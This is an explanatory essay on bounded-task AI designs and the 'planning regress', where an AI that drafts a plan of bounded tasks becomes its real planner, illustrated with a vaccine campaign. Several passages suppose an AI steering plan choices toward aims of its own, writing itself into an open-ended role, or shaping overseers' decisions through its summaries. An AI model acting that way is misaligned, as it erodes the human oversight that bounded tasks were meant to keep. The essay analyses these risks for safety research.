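# When an AI writes the plan: the planning regress in bounded-task AI

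## What is a bounded AI task, and why build a large plan out of such tasks?

In AI safety research, a bounded task is one that an AI system can finish with limited time, effort and resources, after which the system stops. Translating a contract is a bounded task, but improving public health isn't, because no amount of work completes it. The distinction matters most for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Many researchers doubt that anyone knows how to give such a system a lasting goal and safely leave it to act on its own. One proposal is to build the system anyway but give it only bounded tasks. Humans would combine these tasks into a plan by choosing them and setting their order and conditions, to bring about an outcome that no single task achieves.

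Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and an early writer on the control of advanced AI, developed much of the vocabulary. He uses the term "Task AGI" for a generally capable AI that carries out a series of limited orders from humans.

### What makes a task bounded

Yudkowsky's page *Task goal* defines a task more strictly than the everyday idea of a job with an end. A goal counts as a task only if the AI can satisfy it as fully as possible while working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time, with limited effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is not a task, because more effort always yields more paperclips.

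The "sorcerer's apprentice" episode in Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron and it floods the workshop, can illustrate a subtler failure. Suppose Mickey had added a deadline of 1 p.m. and the broomstick ran on a simple score: 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by then, 0 if it isn't. The job still isn't bounded, even though it has a place, a time and a top score. A machine that maximizes its expected score is maximizing the probability that the cauldron is full enough, and that probability never reaches exactly 1 because the camera might be faulty or the memory corrupted. If one more bucket raises the probability from 0.99 to 0.999, the machine pours it and then keeps pouring, because there is always a slightly better policy that takes slightly more work.

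Yudkowsky's repair changes the decision rule but not the goal. The machine accepts any policy that gives at least a 95% probability of a cauldron at least 90% full, carries it out, and does no more. This seems to be a bounded task, "so far as we know", but it isn't yet a safe one. A policy that floods the workshop also meets the 95% threshold, and the rule doesn't forbid damage after 1 p.m., so the machine would need separate limits on side effects and on how hard it searches for solutions. Every process inside it would also need a stopping point. A routine that improves memory efficiency "as far as possible" would make the machine's effort open-ended again. Careful wording therefore can't make a task bounded unless the system that receives the order also makes decisions in a bounded way.

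A bounded task can be large. One example on Yudkowsky's page *Task-directed AGI* is an order to paint all cars pink, which would affect every country but would still have an end.

### Genies and sovereigns

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already made a similar distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014). A "genie" is an AI that carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one, while a "sovereign" has an "open-ended mandate" to act in the world toward broad and possibly very long-range objectives. Yudkowsky treats "Task AGI" as another name for Bostrom's genie.

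The useful difference between a genie and a sovereign is how much say humans keep while the AI works. The names misleadingly suggest a difference in power. The researcher Katja Grace, who summarized the chapter for a reading group in *Superintelligence 15* (2014), pointed out that an AI with an ordinary office job would count as a sovereign if it ran its own affairs. She also reported Bostrom's view that the line between genie and sovereign is fine, and that each type could more or less emulate the others. A genie with a broad enough command behaves much like a sovereign until the command is complete.

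### Why a Task AGI might be safer

*Task-directed AGI* gives several reasons to expect a Task AGI to be easier to build safely than a sovereign. One is that a Task AGI can ask its user questions before and during the task. An AI told to find the cheapest supplier of glass vials, for example, can ask whether a supplier under trade sanctions counts. Much depends on Yudkowsky's condition that the system must recognize the situation as ambiguous. If it doesn't, it won't ask, and some of the worst mistakes could occur in those cases.

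An AI's powers can also be limited. A system that only has to schedule refrigerated trucks doesn't need to improve itself indefinitely, and its designers might bar it from modeling human minds in any detail. *Limited AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes the aim as "don't run the search", rather than running a dangerous search and hoping for a harmless answer. One obstacle it lists is that more resources and more intelligence help with nearly any goal, so designers would have to counter the pull toward acquiring them in every part of the system. Another is that a general intelligence uses the same machinery for cars and planes, so an engineer couldn't set its skill with each to a different strength.

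Bounded tasks also end. The AI completes each order within a limited region of space and time, so people can look at the result before they give another. In comparing the types of AI, Bostrom likewise counts it as an advantage of the genie that operators can break a change into stages and review each one.

The last reason is that a bounded task is plausibly easier to specify than everything humans value, which a sovereign would need to be told. It is still hard to specify, since to get a cure for cancer, someone must convey to the AI what a cure is and that it mustn't kill the patients or cause other serious harm. Yudkowsky's earlier essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* illustrates how much even a small request leaves unsaid. It imagines a device that resets time until events score well on a function the user has defined, and a user who wants to save their mother from a burning building.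 As a safety feature, the device has a button for the user to press if the result is regrettable, and the function heavily penalizes any future in which someone presses it. A future in which a burning beam kills the user just before they reach the button avoids that penalty and scores very well.

How much safety all this adds is a matter of judgment, since nobody had built these designs when Yudkowsky and Bostrom wrote. Yudkowsky estimates that moving from a sovereign to a Task AGI might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". In a discussion on the same page with Paul Christiano, a researcher known for work on training AI from human feedback, Yudkowsky put the probability that a sovereign is a lot harder to build at above 50%. But Yudkowsky also gave some probability to a world in which nearly all the difficulty lies in getting an AI to do anything one specifies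 at all, so that a sovereign would be only about 1% harder.

Whoever holds a Task AGI, however, faces the temptation to misuse it for as long as they hold it, whereas the builders of a sovereign face that temptation mainly during development. A Task AGI also offers only limited protection against foolish orders from its operator. Partly for such reasons, Bostrom didn't think it was obvious how the types ranked in safety.

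### Large aims, human planners

A small job such as translating one contract needs no plan, but the interest in bounded tasks comes from people who want early AGI to do something very large. In this literature, a pivotal act is a beneficial action big enough to settle, or nearly settle, whether humanity survives the arrival of advanced AI. The usual example is preventing every other developer from building an AGI that would destroy the world.

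The argument for aiming so high is that one well-behaved AGI doesn't make the next one safe. If other groups can build their own soon afterwards (six months later, by Yudkowsky's estimate in *Minimality principle* (2017)), somebody has to use the first system to prevent disaster. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch calls the arguments for forcibly shutting down all other AGI projects flawed, and holds that the conclusion harms the institutions that adopt it. The case for bounded tasks can hold whoever is right, because many less drastic aims are also too large for any one task.

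*Minimality principle* also gives a reason to divide a large aim into smaller tasks. Yudkowsky considers the least dangerous plan to be the one that requires the least dangerous thinking from the AI, even if another plan has fewer risky-looking physical steps. His example of dangerous thinking is searching every possible domain for strategies to reach a goal. A cautious design would keep most searches within one domain and make wider ones rare, visible to the programmers and subject to their permission. Separate tasks in chemistry, logistics and law fit that design, but a single order covering all three doesn't, even if it has a clear end, because the AI would have to work out how to combine the three kinds of work.

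Somebody still has to do that fitting. The planner is whatever person, system or procedure does most of the selecting that determines which plan is carried out. In Yudkowsky's scheme the planner is human. The orders come from people, and the argument about specification assumes that users can identify goals that are worth achieving and large enough to matter. In the discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky said that forecasting the distant future "is up to the humans". The AI implements the short-term goals its programmers select, which turns out well if the programmers have correctly linked those goals to long-term outcomes.

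Christiano thought this had a serious drawback and added little safety. A genie needs a person in every medium- or long-term decision, and Christiano expected that to become impractical quickly. Grace's notes on oversight suggest that the burden depends on how detailed the oversight is. Checking in with an AI once a day might take little effort, while understanding each of its decisions about internal resources could slow it drastically, and closely supervised systems might then lose out to autonomous ones. Christiano added that the "human ability" to find good strategies must really mean the ability of humans working together with other genies. That seems right, but it creates a problem, because a genie that helps write the plan has taken on some of the planner's work.

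Developers have moved toward letting the AI plan. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) describes systems that break a goal into parts, judge partial results, revise their plan and decide when to stop, often with access to files, databases and the web. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says high capability could in theory come without the pursuit of long-term goals, but predicts that the most impactful systems will be fully autonomous agents. So a developer who has humans do the planning gives up a capability that other developers already use.

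### The running example: a vaccine within a year

Suppose a new virus appears and a public health agency wants a vaccine against it in wide use within a year. The agency has a Task AGI and will give it only bounded tasks. Eight that might serve, with invented figures here and below:

| Task | The AI stops once it has delivered |
|---|---|
| Design | Twenty candidate vaccines, ranked by expected antibody response |
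| Animal results | A report on which candidates protected animals |
| Trial protocol | A protocol for a trial with 30,000 volunteers |
| Production | A process for making one named candidate at one named plant |
| Supplies | A list of firms able to provide vials and syringes for 500 million doses |
| Approval | A complete application to one regulator, based on the trial data |
| Delivery | A shipping schedule for a stated number of doses and a stated list of clinics |
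| Public information | Leaflets in forty languages that answer common worries |

Each item has an end, and a specialist could check each result, but the list still isn't a plan. Suppose the work that follows from these tasks takes one month for design, one for animal studies, five for the trial, five to prepare the plant and build up stock, one for approval and three for delivery. If each step waits for the one before it, the work takes sixteen months and the agency misses its target. If the plant work starts at the same time as the trial, the total falls to eleven months, even though the tasks are the same and the AI does them equally well.

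The faster order is riskier because the agency must pick a candidate for the plant before it knows whether that candidate works. If the candidate has a 50% chance of working, the agency is equally likely to end up with five months' worth of useless doses. Making two such candidates at once raises the chance that at least one works to 75%, if their outcomes are independent, but roughly doubles the cost. Someone also has to set the conditions, such as whether poor early results should halt production. None of the eight tasks includes making these decisions.

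The choice and wording of the tasks matter as much as their order. Suppose the vaccine candidate with the strongest antibody response has to be stored at −70 °C, while the runner-up keeps in an ordinary refrigerator. The design task ranks candidates by antibody response, so the agency picks the first. The delivery task then produces a correct schedule for every clinic with a deep freezer, but the rural clinics don't have one and get no vaccine. Whoever wrote the ranking rule determined that outcome, perhaps without realizing it. The choice of tasks matters too. If the agency had left out the leaflet task, doses might have expired unused. It could also have skipped the design task and tested an existing vaccine developed for a related virus.

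The safeguards of a Task AGI give little help with any of this. The AI can ask which clinics the agency means, but when it is told to write a shipping schedule, it has no reason to ask whether the plant should have opened in month three. Its limits and stopping points apply to one task at a time, so eight safe tasks can still add up to a useless or harmful campaign. The agency's staff have to see how the tasks fit together. If the AI is capable, they will be tempted to ask it to list the tasks and put them in order as well, and if they simply adopt its answer, the AI has become the planner.

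## Why does letting an AI write the plan lead to a regress?

People could try to keep an AI from becoming the planner by dividing the writing of the plan into bounded tasks, as they do with other jobs too large to give an AI in one piece. Someone would still have to decide how to divide it, and that decision is itself a small plan. If an AI makes that decision, the same problem arises one level up, and the resulting chain is the planning regress.

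The argument has four premises:

1. The choice of tasks, with their order and conditions, largely fixes the outcome.
2. Something must make that choice.
3. If an AI drafts the list of tasks and people adopt it, the AI has made the choice.
4. If people divide the drafting into smaller tasks to avoid this, something must choose the division.

Dividing up the drafting also involves choosing tasks, so the argument applies to that division and then to the work of choosing it, and no premise requires the regress to stop.

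### Testing the premises on the vaccine

In the earlier schedules, changing only the order of the tasks saved five months, which supports the claim that the choice of tasks largely determines the outcome. The choice doesn't settle everything, because a candidate that protects animals can still fail in volunteers under any plan. The claim also gets weaker as the tasks get bigger. If the agency asks for twenty candidate vaccines, the AI decides what kind of molecule to use, and that decision could matter more than anything on the agency's list.

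Some planning happens within tasks, and Yudkowsky's scheme gives that part to the AI. *Safe plan identification and verification* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes an AGI that generates an acceptable plan for a task while the user checks it through further questions. A companion page, *Task identification problem*, is about how to communicate "the next task" to the AGI, which presumes that somebody has already picked one. So the AI plans how to do each task, and people plan which tasks to do. But people can set the boundaries of a task almost anywhere. "Get a vaccine into wide use within a year" has an end, so it might count as a single task, and an agency that ordered it would have very little planning left to do.

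It is hard to deny that something must make the choice. W. Ross Ashby, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), describes a driver who wants a new car and rules out those that cost £1,000 or more, then those that can't take five people. The criteria must eventually leave one car, even if the driver has to toss a coin at the end. The coin shows that whatever makes the choice needn't be a mind. If the agency copied its task list from the last epidemic, people who were thinking about a different virus would have done most of the choosing.

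In a real vaccine project, an AI drafted the list. Stanford University's *Researchers create 'virtual scientists' to solve complex biological problems* (2025) describes a "virtual lab" in which a human gives a scientific problem to an AI "principal investigator", which decides what other AI agents the project needs. For a project on new COVID-19 variants, it created agents for immunology, computational biology and machine learning. Every project also has a critic agent. The agents decided early on to work with nanobodies, small fragments of antibodies, rather than ordinary antibodies. Apart from the opening request, the humans' main instruction was to avoid ideas too extravagant to test. James Zou, who led the study, estimated that the humans intervened about 1% of the time. Human colleagues then made the nanobodies, which bound to a recent variant more tightly than existing lab-designed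 antibodies did.

In that project the AI did most of the design planning, as the premise predicts. The humans still had some control, since they had transcripts of every meeting and could redirect the project. If they had rewritten half of the plan, the AI would have made only some of the choices. The premise is about people who adopt the AI's draft mostly unchanged, and they have a good reason to do so, because rewriting it uses up the time the AI saved. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) makes a similar point about driverless taxis. They would be useless to the public if riders had to specify every action on the way, but leaving those actions to the vehicle reduces human control.

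Suppose the agency now tries to avoid having an AI planner by dividing the drafting into five tasks:

- List the tasks in past vaccine campaigns.
- Estimate how long each one takes.
- Find out which tasks depend on which.
- List what could go wrong.
- Arrange everything into the shortest schedule.

All five tasks have an end, but whoever wrote them has already made many of the plan's decisions. The shortest schedule starts the plant before the trial results are in, so requesting it commits the agency to the risk of useless doses before any drafting begins. None of the tasks concerns which clinics have freezers. In the Stanford project, too, the division of labor probably shaped the result. One reason the agents gave for choosing nanobodies was that their small size makes them easier to model, which simplified the machine learning agent's job. A team with a specialist in cold storage might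 have had other priorities.

This supports the fourth premise, but it doesn't show that the choice stays important at every level. A division such as "list, estimate, arrange, check" would suit almost any project, and there may be little left to decide two or three levels up. In a related argument, Ashby says that making a working regulator (a device that keeps a system on course) is itself regulation, so it takes "another regulator".

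### Bounded effort and bounded consequences

An obvious objection is that the agency doesn't need to divide the drafting, because writing a ten-page plan is already a bounded task. The AI writes ten pages, perhaps in a few minutes, and stops.

The objection conflates bounded effort with bounded consequences. A task is bounded in effort if the work ends, and bounded in consequences if its effects stay within a limited region and time. An AI that searches forever for a slightly shorter route for one delivery van has unbounded effort but, apart from the electricity it uses, small consequences. An AI can finish writing the vaccine plan in minutes, but the plan determines where 30,000 volunteers and 500 million doses go, and some of the effects can't be undone. The broomstick on Yudkowsky's *Task goal* page, which can flood the workshop and then stop, is a small example of this gap between effort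 and consequences. The gap is wider with a plan because the harm can come entirely from people who carry it out after the AI has finished.

Yudkowsky's definition of a task requires a bounded part of space, and whether writing a plan meets it depends on how the AI scores its drafts. If the AI scores only the document (whether it has ten pages, every task has an end, and the dates are consistent), it is optimizing ten pages. If it scores each draft by how many people it expects the campaign to protect, it is optimizing a year of events across a whole country. An agency that wants a plan that works will be inclined to use the second score.

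Limits on side effects don't obviously solve this. A limit on only the AI's own actions would cover just the ten pages of text it writes. If the limit also covered what people do after reading those pages, the AI would have to forecast the whole campaign, and part of the case for bounded tasks was that they avoid that kind of long-range reasoning.

A plan can also assign work to the AI that wrote it. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, argues in *Tools want to become agents* (2014) that when people ask an AI for the best plan within their resources, the AI is one of those resources, and an unusually effective one. A very good vaccine plan might therefore have the AI run the plant from month four onward and adjust production as it sees fit. If the agency followed such a plan, the AI's few minutes of bounded work would lead to an open-ended job.

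### Counting the selection in bits

The third premise depends on who does most of the selecting, which can be roughly measured in bits. One bit of selection halves the number of possibilities, so picking one of two plans takes one bit, one of four takes two, and one of eight takes three. In general, picking one of *N* equally likely possibilities takes log₂ *N* bits.

Suppose a plan has 12 steps and 1,000 possible tasks at each step. There are 1,000¹², or 10³⁶, possible plans. Each step takes log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97 bits to specify, so the whole plan takes about 120 bits. If an AI writes eight finished plans and a human picks one, the human supplies three of those bits, or 2.5%, and the AI supplies the other 117.

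We can add the shares this way because, as Ashby shows, when several selectors work in stages, the total selection can't exceed the sum of their contributions. Picking one card from a pack of 52 takes 5.7 bits, so if one person makes a 2-bit choice and another a 3-bit choice, at least 0.7 bits must come from another source.

The three bits are also a maximum, reached only if the human is equally likely to pick any of the eight plans. If the AI ranks the plans, and the human takes the top one nine times in ten and otherwise picks evenly among the other seven, the human adds only about 0.75 bits on average. A human who always takes the top plan adds nothing. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, used information theory in a similar way to measure the human's causal share in the outcomes of automated systems, with autonomous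 weapons as their main example. They found that this share is often low even when the human has major functions, and for that reason they call broad policies of keeping a "human in the loop" misleading. They assume a stable system whose human and machine parts are both well understood, which is unlikely to hold for a vaccine campaign that happens once.

The human could be credited with more than three bits, since the agency also set the goal. Suppose that one in a million possible plans would get the vaccine out within a year. Requiring this rules out all the others, which is worth about 20 bits. Even if the agency gets full credit for those bits, although the AI did the searching, it has supplied 23 bits and the AI 97. The AI uses its 97 bits to choose among plans that all meet the deadline but may differ in who gets the first doses, which firms get the contracts and how much of the work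 goes to the AI, so an AI with aims of its own would have plenty of room to pursue them.

Other ways of dividing the credit are much kinder to the human. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, measure how surprising a text would be for a language model with and without the human's input. If *I(y)* is the surprise of the output by itself, in bits, and *I(y|x)* is what remains once the model has the input, the human's contribution is

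1 − *I(y|x)* / *I(y)*.

The human's share of the credit came to 92.86% in one case of editing and 16.14% in one case of creative writing. The formula also matched the judgments of human annotators in about 96% of the pairs they compared, though the researchers had picked pairs with a clear gap between the two scores. For planning, the formula can give a strange result. If an AI always returned the same plan for the same request, a human who typed one line would get 100% of the credit, because the request would leave no uncertainty about the plan. That score fairly measures how far the request determines the plan, but the human has hardly chosen a plan they couldn't have predicted.

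### What the count leaves out

Every such count depends on which possibilities are included. In one exercise, Ashby asks how much design goes into a penny stamp. If the stamp consists of 15,000 dots, each with ten possible shades, the answer is about 50,000 bits. If the Queen picks it from three finished designs, the answer is about 1.6. Both are correct because the stamp has no fixed amount of design, and the measure applies only to a choice from a particular set. The vaccine plan's 120 bits likewise depend on treating 1,000 tasks as equally plausible at each step. Nobody would seriously consider most of them, and with only 30 sensible options per step the total falls to 59 bits, of which the human's three would still be a small share.

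A more serious problem is that bits don't measure importance. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) counts in bits how unlikely it is that a result at least as good would come about by chance. It gives the example of a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, which takes one bit to set. In the vaccine plan, whether to give the vaccine to infants is a one-bit decision that matters enormously. Specifying the order in which the AI translates forty leaflets takes about 159 bits, even though the order hardly matters.

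Adding importance to the measure has proved difficult. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), by the LessWrong author mattmacdermott, reviews several proposals. Yudkowsky's version uses only the ranking of outcomes, so the second best of eight always scores two bits, whether it is nearly as good as the best or nearly as bad as the worst. Versions that also use the size of the differences have other problems. In one, adding a terrible outcome that has no chance of happening can make the score arbitrarily low.

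A veto is the clearest example of what the count misses. Suppose the campaign can't begin without the health minister's signature. The choice to sign or refuse is worth at most one bit, but it decides whether the campaign happens. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2018) captures this by setting a person's degree of responsibility for an outcome at 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that person's choice became decisive. In a 6–5 election, each voter on the winning side has a responsibility of 1. In an 11–0 election, five others would have to switch first, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. The minister's signature is already decisive, so the minister's responsibility for the campaign is 1.

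However, this measure doesn't settle who the planner is. If no other plan was ready, the AI's draft was also decisive and also scores 1. The scores aren't shares of a whole, so they can't show who did more. A veto is also limited, because the minister can use it to stop a plan that leaves out the rural clinics but not to produce one that includes them. A veto helps only if the minister can tell what is wrong with the plan, which may depend on the AI's own summary of it, as Armstrong points out in *Tools versus agents*.

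The count in bits is therefore good evidence about who wrote the plan and weaker evidence about who controls what happens. The 2.5% figure is enough to show that a human who picks one of eight finished plans isn't the planner in the sense used here, though the human's choice may still matter.

### Two questions in one word

The word "regress" runs together two questions: whether the chain of planners stops, and who holds control where it stops.

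In practice the chain always stops. People do write plans, so this regress differs from some older ones in philosophy, which try to show that a process could never start. The virus is spreading, and the agency will eventually begin with whatever plan it has. By then, the chain might have ended with an official who wrote the drafting tasks by hand, with a template from the last epidemic, or with an AI whose draft nobody divided any further.

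It is harder to tell who controls the plan, because control needn't lie where the chain ends. Suppose the agency's director writes the five drafting tasks personally, picking each from 50 possibilities. The chain then ends with a human, but the director's choices contain only 28 bits of information. They can determine at most 28 of the plan's 120 bits, and the AI that carries out the drafting tasks determines most of the rest. Conversely, if an AI divides the drafting among human specialists, the chain ends with an AI, but people make most of the choices.

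Control can also be divided. *Decomposing agency* separates four things an agent usually has: goals, the ability to act, an understanding of its situation, and the capacity to plan. Different parts of a system can supply them. If the agency kept the goal and the trucks while the AI did the planning, it would be hard to name one party in control.

There are five main candidates for where the chain might end:

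- A human reads finished plans and chooses one.
- People divide the plan-writing so finely that no part does enough selecting to count as a planner.
- People trust the whole plan to an unbounded planner, an AI that searches over long-range plans with no fixed limit on what it considers.
- One system, the generator, proposes plans, and a separate evaluator scores or rejects them. Krippendorff, in *Intelligence Amplification*, describes an early version of this idea from Ashby, in which the two parts exchange information until a proposal meets a criterion that comes from outside.
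- Nobody writes out the whole plan, and a human approves each step when the AI proposes it.

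## How have philosophers and computer scientists stopped similar regresses?

The planning regress resembles older problems. Philosophers of mind asked how anyone could think intelligently without first planning the thought, and decision theorists asked how anyone could rationally stop deliberating. Programmers later faced a practical version, because software that keeps planning how to plan never does anything.

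### Skill without a prior plan

In *The Concept of Mind*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1949) attacked what he called the "intellectualist legend", the view that an action is intelligent only if the person first considers the right rule and then carries it out. On this view, a chef has to recite the recipe mentally before cooking. But people can also consider a rule well or badly. If doing that well required another step of considering beforehand, nobody could ever begin. Ryle describes this earlier step as "planning to plan", which could itself be shrewd or silly.

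He finds the problem both in choosing a rule and in applying it. A man about to rescue a swimmer could think of thousands of maxims, including cooking recipes, and it takes intelligence to think of a relevant one. Applying the rule is also a problem because rules don't cover every detail of a situation. A soldier who accepts all of Clausewitz's principles of strategy still has to see how they fit the battle in front of him, and he would have to do the same with any further principle about how to apply them.

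Ryle answers that intelligence lies in the way someone acts, so an intelligent act doesn't need an earlier act to make it intelligent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* explains, he contrasts "knowing that", which here means considering instructions to guide one's actions, with "knowing how", the ability to act intelligently without doing so. A boy learning chess may recite the rules during his first few games. Later he makes permitted moves and protests when his opponent makes a forbidden one, without reciting the rules, and he may even forget how to state them. Another boy could learn by watching, without ever hearing the rules.

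This is more than habit. Drill produces the same response each time, but a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark tests each step and learns from mistakes along the way.

An official who has worked through several epidemics might draw on skill to write the vaccine agency's five drafting tasks. The official still has to choose how to divide the drafting, but can do so without another plan. A sufficiently skilled AI could do the same. This can make the AI hard to oversee, because skill can be hard to put into words. Ryle's example is a wit who makes good jokes but can't give the recipe for them. A skilled planner might likewise be unable to state its criteria for dividing the work, which would leave the agency with little to check except the division itself.

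### Smaller minds that get simpler

Theories of how the mind works face a related objection. If we explain sight by supposing that a little person in the head watches a screen, we must then explain how the little person sees. Lancaster University's *Homunculus problem* compares the result to a set of Russian dolls.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *Brainstorms*, replied that the little people, or homunculi, needn't all be equally clever. A programmer who wants a computer to understand questions in English splits the problem into smaller ones, such as recognizing that a sentence is a question and telling its subject from its predicate. At first the boxes in the flow chart have names like "evaluator" and "overseer", as if each held an intelligent worker. The programmer then splits each worker into a team of less clever ones, until a worker only has to pick the larger of two numbers,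 which a machine can do. Dennett regards the talk of little workers as a loan of intelligence, because it assumes intelligence that hasn't yet been explained. A program that runs no longer depends on that assumption.

Making the workers simple also makes them less versatile. They can be simple only because each one handles a narrow kind of material that other parts of the system have already prepared. Proposals for humans to answer hard questions by splitting them into ever smaller ones rely on the same idea.

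The reply works only if each level is easier than the one above it, and nothing guarantees that for planning. Arranging tasks into the shortest schedule is easier than running a vaccine campaign, but deciding which drafting tasks to set may be as hard as anything in the plan. Dennett's chain also runs down from a design the programmer already has to the parts that carry it out, while the planning regress runs up to whoever drew the flow chart.

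In *Competition in the brain*, Dennett (2008) still considered the strategy basically right but thought he had stopped the regress "at least one step too early". He had pictured the parts as members of an orderly committee, but he came to think that neurons compete with one another for energy and for influence over the networks they belong to. If so, making the parts of a planning system far too simple to plan anything wouldn't by itself make them follow instructions.

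### Deciding how to decide

Thinking takes time, so a sensible person must sometimes stop thinking and act. The statistician Leonard Savage noticed that standard decision theory doesn't account for this. Under the theory, a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute it first, even if the computation cost more than the prize. The obvious fix, weighing the benefits of more thinking against the time and effort it takes, itself requires thought, and so does deciding how carefully to weigh them.

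The economist Barton Lipman's *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991) addresses this regress directly. In a version of his example, someone can take either $100 or an offer that pays $200 if a particular 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. The person knows this rule but not which amount they would get. They could choose immediately or first try to work out the answer by computer. If they aren't sure the computer can do it, they could buy a book of algorithms or learn a new programming language, but they may be unsure about those options too.

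Lipman arranges the options in levels. Level 0 contains the basic actions. Level 1 adds procedures for choosing among them, level 2 adds procedures for choosing among the procedures, and so on. He asks whether the list is ever complete, in the sense that it already includes every available way to reduce the person's uncertainty about what is on it. If *U(O)* is the uncertainty about a set of options *O*, and *D* gives the options available for someone with that uncertainty, a complete list satisfies

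*O* = *D(U(O))*.

Mathematicians call such a set a fixed point, because applying the step that adds options leaves it unchanged.

Going through levels 1, 2, 3 and so on forever generally doesn't reach a level where new options stop appearing. For example, a procedure might perform a computation from the first level, then one that only becomes available at the second, then one from the third, and so on without end. This procedure doesn't belong to any numbered level, so it becomes an option only after all of them. Lipman therefore continues the levels past the infinite sequence, using the transfinite numbers that mathematicians use to count beyond infinity, and proves that eventually no new options appear. His proof assumes a limit on how many aspects of the person's uncertainty a single computation can draw on, although the limit can be infinite. The ordinary sequence is enough if that limit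 is finite, each computation has finitely many possible outcomes, and each procedure has a maximum number of steps. An agency with a deadline probably meets these conditions.

The result shows that an economic model can consistently assume both that people think imperfectly and that they choose the best option as they see it, because the options can include every way of thinking further. The economist works through the levels of the regress while building the model, and the person in the model never does. Even the economist learns only that a complete list of options exists, because the proof doesn't show how to construct it.

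The vaccine agency can't use the theorem to decide whether to spend another week on its schedule. Lipman takes people's perceptions of their options as given, however mistaken, and remarks that no procedure can resolve uncertainty about that procedure itself. Deliberation therefore ends with a judgment based on how the options look to someone who hasn't fully examined them. If the agency's impression of its options comes from an AI's summary, the AI has some influence over when the agency stops deliberating and what it then does.

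### Stopping rules in software

Programmers had to make planning stop in practice. *Planning and Meta-Planning* (1981), by the computer scientist Mark Stefik, describes an early solution called MOLGEN, a program that planned gene-cloning experiments. Its bottom layer dealt with laboratory objects and operations. The layer above designed the plan, for example by proposing a step or making a vague step more specific. A third, strategic layer determined which part of the plan to work on, when to return to a postponed step, when to guess, and when to undo a bad guess.

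A fourth planner could have managed MOLGEN's strategy layer, but Stefik used a simple interpreter instead, a loop that carried out the strategic steps. He had moved so many of the decisions into the layers below that few were left for the interpreter. The chain of planners ends with this interpreter, but the plan came mostly from the knowledge and strategies that people had written into the other layers.

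In *Principles of Metareasoning* (1989), Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald offered a way for a program to decide whether one more computation is worthwhile. The program estimates how much the computation would improve its choice of action, then subtracts the loss from the delay. If no available computation has a positive net value, the program stops and acts.

Suppose the vaccine agency must choose between two plants. Plant A will take 150 days to prepare. Plant B is equally likely to take 120 or 200 days, an average of 160, so the agency currently prefers A. An inspection of B would show which it is. Half the time the agency would switch to B and save 30 days, so the inspection saves 15 days on average. If the inspection takes 5 days, the average net gain is 10 days and the agency should inspect. If it takes 20, the agency loses 5 days on average and should start work at plant A instead.

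Calculating this also takes time, and the regress would return if the program had to work out whether the calculation was worth making. Russell and Wefald avoid this by having the program make a quick estimate every time. The simplest version evaluates each computation as though it were the last one before acting, which can go wrong. Suppose plant B takes 120 days only if its machinery and its water supply are both sound, and each has a 50% chance of being so. One good inspection result would bring B's average down to 160 days, still worse than A. Neither inspection can change the decision by itself, so the program makes neither. But there is a one-in-four chance that both results would be good, which would save 30 days. That is an average saving of 7.5 days, so making both inspections is well worthwhile if each takes a day.

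Another way to stop the regress is to treat a plan as a commitment. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) proposes a design in which an agent's existing plans narrow what it has to think about next. An agent that plans to attend a meeting, for example, has to work out how to get there and can rule out anything that would prevent it from attending. The agent uses a quick filter to discard options that conflict with its plans, and deliberates only about the rest. Because the world can change, the design also includes an override, a set of conditions under which the agent considers an option despite the conflict.

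Their example is a repair robot that sets out to replace the picture tube in a faulty display. On arrival, it finds that someone has turned the contrast down. The override makes the robot reconsider, which saves an expensive tube. In another case, the robot finds that it could repair the old tube and works out that this is slightly better than replacing it. The improvement is too small to justify the deliberation, so the robot would have done better to carry on as planned. In a third, it ignores a slightly better spare tube that it could easily have compared with its own.

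No setting of the override avoids every such mistake. If designers make the robot less likely to waste time reconsidering, it will miss more good opportunities, and vice versa. Bratman and colleagues argue that a robot that reconsidered exactly when doing so would lead to a worthwhile change might as well skip the deliberation and make the change whenever the override was triggered. A useful stopping rule therefore can't depend on knowing what further deliberation would reveal.

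The conditions for reopening a plan can matter a great deal. Suppose the agency adopts its vaccine plan and agrees to reopen it only if the candidate fails in the trial or the plant breaks down. Somebody then notices that the rural clinics have no deep freezers. The plan goes ahead anyway because this problem isn't on the list of exceptions, so whoever wrote the list has decided that the clinics' lack of freezers won't stop the plan.

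### Where the last level comes from

All of these chains stop, and the ones in software stop at an interpreter, a formula or a list of exceptions that a person wrote. Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent might eventually adjust its own override, for instance by reconsidering less often if it notices that it is wasting time. But it would need a rule for making these adjustments, and at first its designer would have to supply that rule too.

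Dennett gives a more general argument about where designs come from. If a programmer supplies an entire new design, the system hasn't redesigned itself. If the old design already guaranteed the new one, the credit belongs to whatever produced the old design. Otherwise, something that nobody designed has entered the process, and the system must already be able to keep the useful contributions and reject the rest. Dennett argues that this ability must also have an origin, which is ultimately trial and error, either in learning or in natural selection. He adds that we can't tell by inspection whether a stroke of genius was a fresh invention or the late result of some earlier process, and that it matters little which it was.

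Where the last level came from matters more when the question is who controls a plan. If a programmer wrote it, people can read it, object to it and ask for a change. Evolution, by contrast, had no intentions that anyone could consult. Many current AI systems fall in between, because developers choose the training but don't write the decision procedure that results.

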